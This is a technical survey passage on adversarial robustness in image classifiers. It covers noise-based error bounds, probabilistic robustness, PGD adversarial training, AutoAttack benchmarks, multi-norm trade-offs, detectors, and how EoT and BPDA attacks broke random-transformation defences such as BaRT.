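
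A theorem gives a stronger result for noisy images. If a classifier's error rate in the noise is $\mu$, and $\mu$ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, whatever the shape of the region where the classifier errs. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no other shape keeps errors further away at the same error rate. The five networks that Ford and colleagues examined were already close to the limit, so a developer would have to reduce their error rate in noise to push errors much further from noisy images.

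Training on noise reduces the error rate on noisy images, but not to zero. One CIFAR-10 network trained with $\sigma=0.15$ classified 99.9 per cent of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5 per cent of test images with the same level of noise. Training on noise also increased the distance from an image to its nearest error, though less than adversarial training did.

The link between the two kinds of error has exceptions. Ford and colleagues found an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small adversarial changes better than an ordinary network but was no more accurate on noisy images. They attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial task for which they could approximate unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors occurred mostly near the true boundary between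 classes, where people also found the images difficult. Adversarial examples existed almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacker to images the task could produce removed 90 per cent of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

Testing in noise can also expose a defence that does not work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had appeared to stop attacks only because they made gradients useless, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Failing this easy test is therefore a warning sign. Passing it is much weaker evidence that a defence works, because a network that withstands nearly all random changes can still fail on almost every change an attacker chooses.

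### Probabilistic robustness

Robey and colleagues trained a network with exactly that combination of strengths and weaknesses. They aimed for probabilistic robustness, which tolerates errors on a share $\rho$ of the allowed changes, by minimising the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of random changes, a quantity that finance calls conditional value at risk:

$$\min_\alpha\left[\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\max\big(0,\;L(f(t(x;\theta)),y)-\alpha\big)\right]$$

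Transformations with a loss below the threshold $\alpha$ do not affect the weights, so training concentrates on the difficult ones without searching for the worst.

On CIFAR-10, they let noise change each colour value by up to 8/255 and drew 100 random changes per image. Their network was right on at least 99 per cent of the changes for 88.6 per cent of images, compared with 79.2 per cent for ordinary training and 82.3 per cent for adversarial training. It also classified 93.8 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 84.4 per cent for adversarial training. But a gradient attack limited to the same 8/255 change reduced its accuracy to 0.7 per cent, compared with 47.1 per cent for the adversarially trained network.

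The $\sqrt d$ argument explains why this kind of robustness is easy to achieve and why it gives weak protection against an attacker. For 99 per cent of random changes of length $\varepsilon$ to a CIFAR-10 image, the part that points towards a flat boundary is shorter than $2.33\,\varepsilon/\sqrt d$, or $0.042\,\varepsilon$. A classifier can therefore withstand 99 per cent of the changes with a boundary only $0.042\,\varepsilon$ away, but needs a distance of $\varepsilon$ to withstand all of them. Robey and colleagues proved a related result for a simple model with two bell-shaped classes. The accuracy a linear classifier must give up shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows if $\rho$ is above zero, but not if $\rho$ is zero.

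It is less clear whether a special training method is needed. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 models and concluded that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed to improve it. But their scores count only images that a network classifies correctly without noise, so the scores don't reflect the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that a network classifies correctly both before and after noise is added.

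| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Clean images | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.9% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 0% |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.9% | 88.7% | 61.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.3% |

By this count, plain training on random noise is best when the noise is weak, and adversarial training is best when the noise is strong. Robey and colleagues' method is not the best at either level, but the version in *PRBench* had lower clean accuracy than they had reported, so it may not have been trained ideally.

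In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) sought a compromise between average and worst-case accuracy. Their method generates adversarial examples partly at random and gives less weight to those with the highest loss. Compared with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised average accuracy in the strongest noise from 77.0 to 80.6 per cent, again counting only images the network classified correctly without noise. In weaker noise, the gain was only 0.3 points. Accuracy against a gradient attack fell from 45.8 to 32.5 per cent. The paper calls this decrease "nominal", but it is a loss of more than a quarter.

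That exchange makes sense only if no attacker is choosing the inputs. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposed an early probabilistic definition of robustness explicitly for non-adversarial settings. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) argues that probabilistic robustness is more practical than worst-case robustness for medical images with natural corruptions. With this measure, a hospital can decide what error rate it will accept.

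The result still depends on the assumed distribution. A network in *PRBench* trained on uniform noise was tested with noise at the 0.12 level, and it kept its correct answer on 70.5 per cent of tests with uniform noise and 49.3 per cent with Gaussian noise. A tester therefore needs evidence about which distortions occur in use, and how often.

Even without an attacker, a network is more likely to make at least one error as it processes more inputs. If it errs on 1 per cent of random changes and a camera sends it 30 independently distorted frames, the chance of at least one error is 26 per cent. A system that averages its answers over the frames may tolerate that, but $\rho$ must be much smaller if a single wrong answer can trigger an irreversible action.

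## Training on worst-case inputs and what it leaves unprotected

When an attacker chooses the inputs, the most widely studied defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_w(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

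The inner maximisation finds the most damaging change $\delta$, and the outer minimisation trains the network to withstand it. If training brought an image's worst-case loss close to zero, no allowed change to that image could fool the network.

### One step of adversarial training

The training program takes a batch of labelled images and attacks each one with projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random change $\delta_0$ within the budget and repeats

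$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_w(x+\delta_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss rises as each colour value increases. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value moves by the same amount, $\alpha$, in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then pulls back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original.

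For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and seven steps, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a pixel's red value is 100 and the random start moves it to 103. If a higher value keeps raising the loss, the attack moves it to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108.

After $K$ attack steps, the program updates the weights using the $n$ altered images in the batch and their correct labels:

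$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_w L\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_{i,K}),y_i\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the update. It then attacks the next batch from scratch, because the new weights have different weaknesses.

This update treats the altered images as fixed, although the worst change to each image depends on the network's weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

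### Why a weak attack gives weak protection

PGD may miss the most damaging change, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst loss:

$$L(f_w(x+\delta_K),y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(f_w(x+\delta),y)$$

Training lowers the left side. If the attack is strong, the two sides are close, so the right side has to fall too. If the attack is weak, the network can learn to defeat it while other changes within the budget remain just as damaging.

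The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a weak attack of this kind. It takes a single step of full size from the original image:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_w(x),y)\big)$$

The single step in FGSM would produce the worst possible change if the loss rose in a straight line across the whole budget, which is nearly true for small budgets. With larger budgets, the loss no longer rises in a straight line, so the step can miss the worst points. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images with larger budgets overfitted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces. These networks had no resistance to PGD and also did poorly on unaltered images.

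In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter made single-step training work by starting the step from a random point within the perturbation budget and stopping training before the network's robustness collapsed. Their small CIFAR-10 network was nearly as robust as Mądry and colleagues' much larger one.

To check whether PGD was missing inputs with much higher loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs reached many different local maxima, but with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, so a network that withstood PGD should also withstand other gradient-based attacks.

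### What adversarial training achieves

Researchers now usually test this kind of robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's label. The fourth alters random square patches of the image and uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network labels it correctly under all four attacks.

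RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, uses AutoAttack for its main score. AutoAttack has white-box access but is not adaptive, because it runs the same way on every network. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, including attacks designed for a particular defence. It excludes randomised networks because testing them with a fixed set of attacks can easily overestimate their robustness.

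| Network | Test and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Clean images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| RobustBench leader, April 2026 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Leading ImageNet network, 2026 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8 per cent accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, so AutoAttack lowered their result by less than two percentage points. Their conjecture about gradient attacks has held up well for this network.

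The top-ranked CIFAR-10 network dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. A vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how the patches relate, scores slightly higher but is not on the ranking. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues report that it reached 74.97 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76 per cent on clean images.

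The ImageNet score from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) may be too high because the network uses MeanSparse, an operation added after training that removes small variations in the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, adding MeanSparse to the leading network seemed to raise its accuracy against AutoAttack from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. Accuracy fell to 73.10 per cent under an adaptive attack that replaced the operation with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, so the apparent gain had come from making AutoAttack less effective.

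Robustness on ImageNet has still improved considerably. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested ten networks under AutoAttack at the same budget. An early network from Engstrom and colleagues' software library scored 32.2 per cent, while the best network scored 53.9 per cent.

Further gains on CIFAR-10 may be slow. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the leading network, measured how robustness grew with network and training set size, and predicted that it would level off at about 90 per cent. They estimated that people would reach a similar limit, because some attacks within the 8/255 budget change the small pictures so much that the original label no longer fits.

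### The cost in accuracy, data and computing

Published robustness results rarely include the accuracy of the same network after ordinary training, so Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 adversarially trained networks. Among designs with a published score for ordinary training, adversarial training at the budgets in the table lowered accuracy on clean images by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The drop was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, but only 4.0 points for CIFAR-10 networks defended against $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5.

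These averages may understate how much accuracy on clean images the best networks lose. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged 93.65 per cent on clean images, close to the score of many ordinary networks of similar design. But some of the robust networks trained on tens or hundreds of millions of extra images, while the published ordinary networks usually did not. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison scored 99.5 per cent.

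Extra images help because adversarially trained networks overfit easily. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but the leading network also trained on 300 million synthetic ones. Wu and colleagues trained their smaller transformer with different shares of synthetic images in each batch. Increasing the share from zero to 90 per cent raised its accuracy from 77.2 to 94.4 per cent on clean images and from 56.9 to 73.8 per cent under 40 steps of PGD.

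They trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises inconsistent answers, much as Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml did for rotations. A larger penalty weight, $\beta$, usually increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Here, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2 to 93.1 per cent, while robustness stayed at about 71 per cent. With enough training data, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness therefore seems weaker than early results suggested, although it has not disappeared.

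Training on worst-case inputs takes more computation because each attack step needs its own gradient. With seven attack steps, one update takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one. Robust networks also have to be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network trained on PGD images could end up assigning every image to the same class, even though it learned the task well with ordinary training.

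Wu and colleagues trained their best network for 10,000 epochs, with ten attack steps per update. Each epoch processes as many images as the training set contains. At 50,000 images per epoch and their reported speed, this would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The same network scored 72.2 per cent under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs, so training five times as long added less than three percentage points.

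Some methods need less computation than adversarial training. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodriguez-Munoz penalised large gradients on unaltered images instead of attacking them. On ImageNet, this gave 52 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 56 per cent for adversarial training with three attack steps, and used 60 per cent as much computation.

### Other norms and larger budgets

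The min-max formula covers only changes within the chosen budget, and every network fails if the budget is large enough. For example, an attacker who can change each pixel's brightness by half the full range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network shows how narrow the protection can be. It kept 89.3 per cent accuracy under the strongest PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets. Engstrom and colleagues cut its accuracy to 1.2 per cent with rotations and shifts. The network also appeared to resist $\ell_2$ changes of up to 4.5, but the attack had probably missed smaller changes that would have fooled it, because the closest 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's comparison were only 2.83 apart.

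Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied whether training could protect a network against several types of change at once, and proved that in a simple statistical model, resistance to one type can rule out resistance to another. In this model, the label $y$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ 95 per cent of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Many weak features are each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is now a small number. A single weak feature is a poor predictor of the label, but the average of all of them predicts it reliably.

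An attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget of 2, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, can reverse the strong feature but cannot move the average of the weak features much, so a classifier that relies on the weak features is safe. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$ can shift every weak feature, moving their mean from $-\eta$ to $\eta$, but cannot reverse the strong feature. A classifier that relies on the strong feature is therefore right 95 per cent of the time under this attack.

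No classifier can resist both attackers. After the $\ell_1$ attack, an input labelled 1 has a strong feature of −1 in 95 per cent of cases and weak features with mean $\eta$. An input labelled −1 has exactly the same distribution after the $\ell_\infty$ attack. The two cases are therefore indistinguishable, and the same is true with the labels exchanged, so a classifier's average accuracy over the two attacks is at most 50 per cent.

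Real images may not behave like this model, but Tramèr and Boneh found similar conflicts on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they trained MNIST networks on $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together, accuracy against the three types was only about 50 per cent. This was partly because the networks learned to make gradients uninformative, which made the attacks used in training too weak.

Scionis and colleagues measured the same problem in newer CIFAR-10 networks. The first two networks in the table have the same design and differ in the norm used for training.

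| Changes used in training | Accuracy with $\ell_1$ budget 12 | Accuracy with $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 | Accuracy with $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| All three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

An $\ell_1$ budget of 12 lets the attacker change 12 colour values across their full range, or spread the same total change over more values. The network trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes had learned to resist small changes everywhere, but large changes in a few places defeated it almost completely. Training on changes to a small number of pixels gave no protection against the $\ell_\infty$ attack, under which one such network classified none of the test images correctly.

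### Unforeseen attacks and broader training

Attackers are not limited to norm-bounded changes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, designed four attacks that few defenders would have trained against: fog, snow, altered JPEG compression and overlaid wavy patterns. These attacks use gradients to choose the most damaging fog or snow for each image, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark draws its fog and snow at random. Existing defences gave little protection, and the researchers concluded that a high score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks gives a narrow picture of robustness.

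Defenders can train on more types of change, and the table partly supports doing so. The network trained on all three norms scored at least 36.0 per cent in each, while the lowest score of the network trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes was 4.4 per cent. But the broader network was much less accurate than the $\ell_\infty$-trained one under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and the network trained only on $\ell_2$ changes beat it in all three norms. This second comparison shows that adding attack types is not always the best way to protect against them, but it does not show that broader training is useless, because the two networks come from different research groups and training methods.

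The network's design can also affect robustness to attacks absent from training. Singh, Croce and Hein found in 2023 that ImageNet networks became more robust to unseen $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks when a few convolutional layers replaced the usual first step of cutting an image into patches.

Scionis and colleagues' results suggest that such differences can be large. Two ImageNet networks trained only on $\ell_\infty$ changes correctly classified 45.3 and 46.1 per cent of images under attack in that norm, but 8.1 and 36.1 per cent under an $\ell_1$ attack with a budget of 40. Three of Singh and colleagues' networks scored between 34.6 and 40.7 per cent under the same $\ell_1$ attack, so they still misclassified most images. All these results concern norms that researchers already know how to test.

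Another proposal is continual training, in which the defender fine-tunes the network whenever a new attack appears. Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* that simple fine-tuning on a new attack weakened resistance to earlier ones. They reduced this loss by penalising how much attacks changed the network's outputs, and tested the method on more than 100 combinations of attacks.

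Continual training narrows the gap for attacks the defender has seen. It cannot protect the network from a new attack until retraining ends, and the attacker can then search the retrained network for new errors. How much this matters depends on whether each new attack is harder to find than the last, which a test on a fixed list of attacks does not measure.

### Audits and proposals from 2026

Scionis and colleagues also tested whether AutoAttack leaves much for a better attack to find. Their attacks search for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest change found for image $x$, accuracy at any budget is the share of images that the attacks have not broken within it:

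$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbf{1}\{d(x)>\varepsilon\}$$

Running the set of attacks once gives accuracy at every perturbation budget, whereas AutoAttack has to run again for each one. A program built the set using 17 networks, repeatedly adding whichever attack improved the result most for the computation it required. The researchers then tested the set on 13 other networks.

At the standard $\ell_\infty$ budgets, the new combination was no stronger than AutoAttack, leaving accuracy 0.2 percentage points higher on average across the 13 networks. For $\ell_2$ attacks, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average, and for one ImageNet network from 20.3 to 15.5 per cent. Published $\ell_\infty$ scores therefore seem fairly accurate for conventional adversarially trained networks, but some $\ell_2$ scores are too high.

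Rankings were less reliable than scores. When the researchers varied the $\ell_2$ budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. The attacks had full access to the weights but were not adaptive, because the researchers did not redesign them for each defence. The researchers warn that their method cannot properly test defences that obscure gradients.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, looked for a network's weakest points rather than its average accuracy. A canary here is a training image to which the auditor deliberately gives a wrong label. Jung and Szyller used an ordinary reference network to choose images that seemed close to a boundary between two classes. If $m(x)$ is the reference network's score for the correct class minus its score for the runner-up, they picked the images with the lowest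 value of

$$m(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

This estimates how much of the top class's lead over the runner-up would remain after the worst change within the budget. The researchers gave the chosen images the runner-up's label, trained the network adversarially, and used PGD to search for a change that restored the correct answer.

When 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images were turned into canaries, a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method learned the wrong label for 67.4 per cent of them. Changing those images by at most 8/255 restored the correct answer for 91.1 per cent, and changing them by at most 4/255 did so for 61.1 per cent. Attacks with the 8/255 limit succeeded on only 36.8 per cent of the ordinary test images that the network classified correctly.

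These two success rates are not directly comparable. The canaries were chosen to be near a boundary, and the attack pushed them back towards labels that the rest of the training data supports. The high rate shows that the network's predictions of these planted labels were easy to change, but it does not mean that attackers could fool the network on 91 per cent of any natural set of images.

The audit did distinguish between defences that performed similarly on standard tests. The TRADES network had a robust accuracy of 49.8 per cent, and the network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method had 51.3 per cent, but the attack reversed only 64.3 per cent of the canaries that the TRADES network had learned. The TRADES network had learned 98 per cent of its canaries, so the sets of learned canaries differed between the two networks.

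The attacker in this audit had full access to the weights and knew the defence, but used standard PGD. For TRADES, Jung and Szyller also adapted the canaries to the trained network by moving them closer to its decision boundary, then retrained the network. After two rounds, the share reversed rose to 73.8 per cent. They also audited two defences with mathematical guarantees, and found no successful attack within a guaranteed radius.

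Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect attacks instead. A second network, the verifier, begins as a copy of the classifier and trains on adversarial examples. The system rejects an input if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's answer. To make the training examples harder, the researchers use activation signatures, which are patterns of internal activity typical of genuine images from each class. They craft these examples to fool both networks while imitating the signature of the wrong class.

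In their adaptive test, the attacker knew how the detector worked and tried to get a wrong label accepted. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255 and a threshold that rejected about 5.6 per cent of clean images, 57.2 per cent of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. Four older detectors let through at least 98 per cent when the attacks targeted them directly. Without adaptive training, the new detector let through 99.8 per cent.

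Without the signatures, the detector let through fewer attacks (51.1 per cent), although its verifier was less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. Most of the benefit therefore came from adversarial training of the verifier. The detector did not clearly beat adversarial training of the classifier either. It stopped about 43 per cent of successful attacks, while a network of the same design resisted about 59 per cent of attacks in Jung and Szyller's test without canaries. The detector's advantage is that the classifier keeps its 93 per cent accuracy on clean images, apart from those the detector wrongly rejects.

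Under an $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 3.0, 95.6 per cent of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 got past the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far had trained it only on $\ell_\infty$ changes, but the size of the attack probably mattered as well as the norm. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of only

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$$

so the $\ell_2$ attacker could make larger changes than any in the verifier's training. On STL-10, a dataset whose original pictures are 96 by 96 pixels, the same calculation gives 5.2, and only 37.6 per cent of successful $\ell_2$ attacks got past. A test that matched the two budgets in size would show more clearly how much protection the detector loses when the norm changes.

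## Random transformations at test time and attacks that average over them

Changing each image at random just before the network classifies it takes less computation than adversarial training, and an attacker who prepares an image in advance cannot know exactly what the network will receive. Engstrom and colleagues used this defence when they combined the network's predictions for rotated and shifted copies of an image by voting. Others used a wider range of transformations to protect networks against attackers who change individual pixels.

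### From random crops to BaRT

The defender trains the network on randomly transformed images so that it can still recognise them. At test time, a program draws $n$ new settings for each image and averages the network's answers. If $q(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities for image $x$, the defended model calculates

$$\bar q(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q\big(t(x;\theta_i)\big),\qquad \theta_i\sim p(\theta)$$

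and returns the label with the highest average. Some versions take a majority vote instead, or use a single draw.

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five transformations on ImageNet photographs. The three simple ones were cropping and enlarging the image, rounding its colours to fewer levels, and JPEG compression. The fourth discarded half the pixels at random and filled the gaps as smoothly as possible. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilt the picture from small patches of clean photographs, choosing at random among the closest matches.

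The network classified 40 to 60 per cent of attacked images correctly when its predictions were averaged over 30 random crops, compared with 76 per cent of clean images without a defence. When the network had also trained on transformed images, the best defence stopped 60 per cent of attacks by a static attacker, who had the network's weights but did not know about the transformations.

Also in 2017, Xie and colleagues proposed enlarging a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placing it at a random position in a blank 331-pixel frame. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The strongest attack they tested, which used a small fixed set of these combinations, reduced accuracy to 32.8 per cent. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner report in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that Xie and colleagues dismissed an attack on a wider range as "computationally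 impossible".

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many individually weak transformations into a defence called BaRT. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists the types, which include swirling, added noise, zooming and changes of colour. For each image, the program picks several transformations and applies them in a random order with random settings. If it picks $k$ transformations from $n$, the number of possible sequences is

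$$\frac{n!}{(n-k)!}$$

as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. Picking 10 from 25 gives about 12 trillion sequences, even before the settings vary. The hope was that no single change to an image could fool the network under so many combinations. NVIDIA's developer site reports that under attack, BaRT still had the correct label among its top five guesses for 57.1 per cent of images, 24 times the rate of earlier defences.

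### Averaging the gradient

The attacker does not need to know which transformation comes next, only how the program chooses it, and under Kerckhoffs' principle that is no secret. The attacker can then look for a change $\delta$ that works for most draws. Expectation over transformation (EoT), which Athalye and three other researchers introduced in 2017, does this by averaging the gradient over $m$ random draws:

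$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,L\big(f(t(x+\delta;\theta)),y\big)\;\approx\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\delta L\big(f(t(x+\delta;\theta_j)),y\big)$$

PGD then takes its usual step with this average, and the attack makes new draws for the next step.

Suppose the gradient for one colour value follows a bell curve across the random transformations, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. The gradient from a single transformation has the correct sign only 63 per cent of the time. The average of the gradients from 30 transformations has a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.55, so it has the correct sign 97 per cent of the time.

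Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EoT) to lower the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' defence from 32.8 per cent to zero, with perturbations of at most 0.031 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten random draws.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that the defence was even weaker than the EoT attack had shown, because plain PGD could break it without averaging at each step. The attack with EoT had used 1,000 steps of 30 draws, or 30,000 gradient calculations per image. PGD with one draw per step succeeded on every image after only 200 calculations. Each step uses a new draw, so a long series of small steps averages over the transformations anyway.

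EoT helped when the randomness was stronger. Against a network with heavy Gaussian noise added to its inputs, 100 steps with 10 draws each produced the attacker's chosen label for 40.3 per cent of images, compared with 34.8 per cent for 1,000 steps with one draw each.

### When a transformation blocks the gradient

Some transformations leave the attacker without a useful gradient. Guo and colleagues' colour rounding moves each value to the nearest of eight levels (0, 1/7, 2/7, ..., 1), so 0.40 and 0.41 both become 3/7, or about 0.429. Because a tiny change to the input leaves the output the same, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

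Rounding does not make the network safer. Raising a value from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the rounded value from 0.429 to 0.571, so rounding makes this change about seven times larger. Images that fool the network still exist, and the attacker only needs another way to find them.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, provides one. The attack applies the real transformation $g$ when it calculates the network's answer, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when it calculates the gradient. Rounding and JPEG compression change an image only slightly, so the simplest approximation treats them as if they did nothing:

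$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA with EoT where necessary and reduced the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' strongest defence to zero.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls gradients "obfuscated" when a defence has made them useless to an attacker. The cause may be rounding or a similar step, randomness, or a calculation so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The paper examined nine defences without mathematical guarantees from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the two defences that held was Mądry and colleagues'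 adversarial training.

Some test results suggest that a defence only blocks gradients. These include a one-step attack doing better than PGD, a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one, and accuracy staying above zero when the attacker can change the image without limit.

Thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, showed such a sign. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80 per cent accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67 per cent on adversarial examples made for a different network. BPDA lowered its accuracy to 30 per cent, below the 47 per cent that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training achieved alone.

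### BaRT under better gradients

BaRT seemed to have withstood both EoT and BPDA in its designers' tests. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, suspected that the BPDA test was weak. It had approximated each transformation with a small neural network trained to imitate it.

They rebuilt BaRT from its published description, with help from its designers, who could not release their code or weights. They tested it on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255 and 40 attack steps. Each copy of an image went through ten transformations.

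| Gradient used by the attack | BaRT with 26 transformations | BaRT with the 21 that have usable gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Every transformation treated as doing nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The imitation networks worked less well than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. Each output pixel of an imitation network depended only on input pixels within about 11 positions, so the network could not reproduce a crop that moves parts of a 224-pixel image much further than that. One bad approximation in a sequence of ten transformations can make the whole gradient inaccurate. The networks were also trained on untransformed images, although most transformations in BaRT receive an image that others have already altered.

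BaRT might still have failed because of its particular settings, so Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build the strongest defence of this type. They started with 33 transformations, all with usable gradients, and searched automatically for the strengths and probabilities that gave the highest accuracy under attack. The final Imagenette version used 18 of the 33, applied up to 14 in sequence to each copy of the input, and averaged the network's answers over 20 copies.

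| Accuracy of the tuned defence | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EoT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with standard EoT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack by Sitawarin and colleagues | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, the standard EoT attack gave an accuracy of 71 per cent for a defence whose true accuracy under attack was at most 6 per cent. AutoAttack was even less effective. It usually stops attacking an image at the first misclassification, but a random defence may misclassify an image on one draw and classify it correctly on the next.

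### The role of gradient variance

Sitawarin and colleagues explain the gap mainly by how much the gradient varies from draw to draw. If $\sigma^2$ now stands for the variance of the estimated gradient, a standard result for smooth, convex problems gives the error after $T$ steps as

$$O\!\left(\frac1T+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt T}\right)$$

When $\sigma$ is large, the second term dominates, and halving the error takes four times as many steps. The formula is only a guide, because attacking a neural network is not a convex problem. In the experiments, though, attacks with lower variance were consistently stronger.

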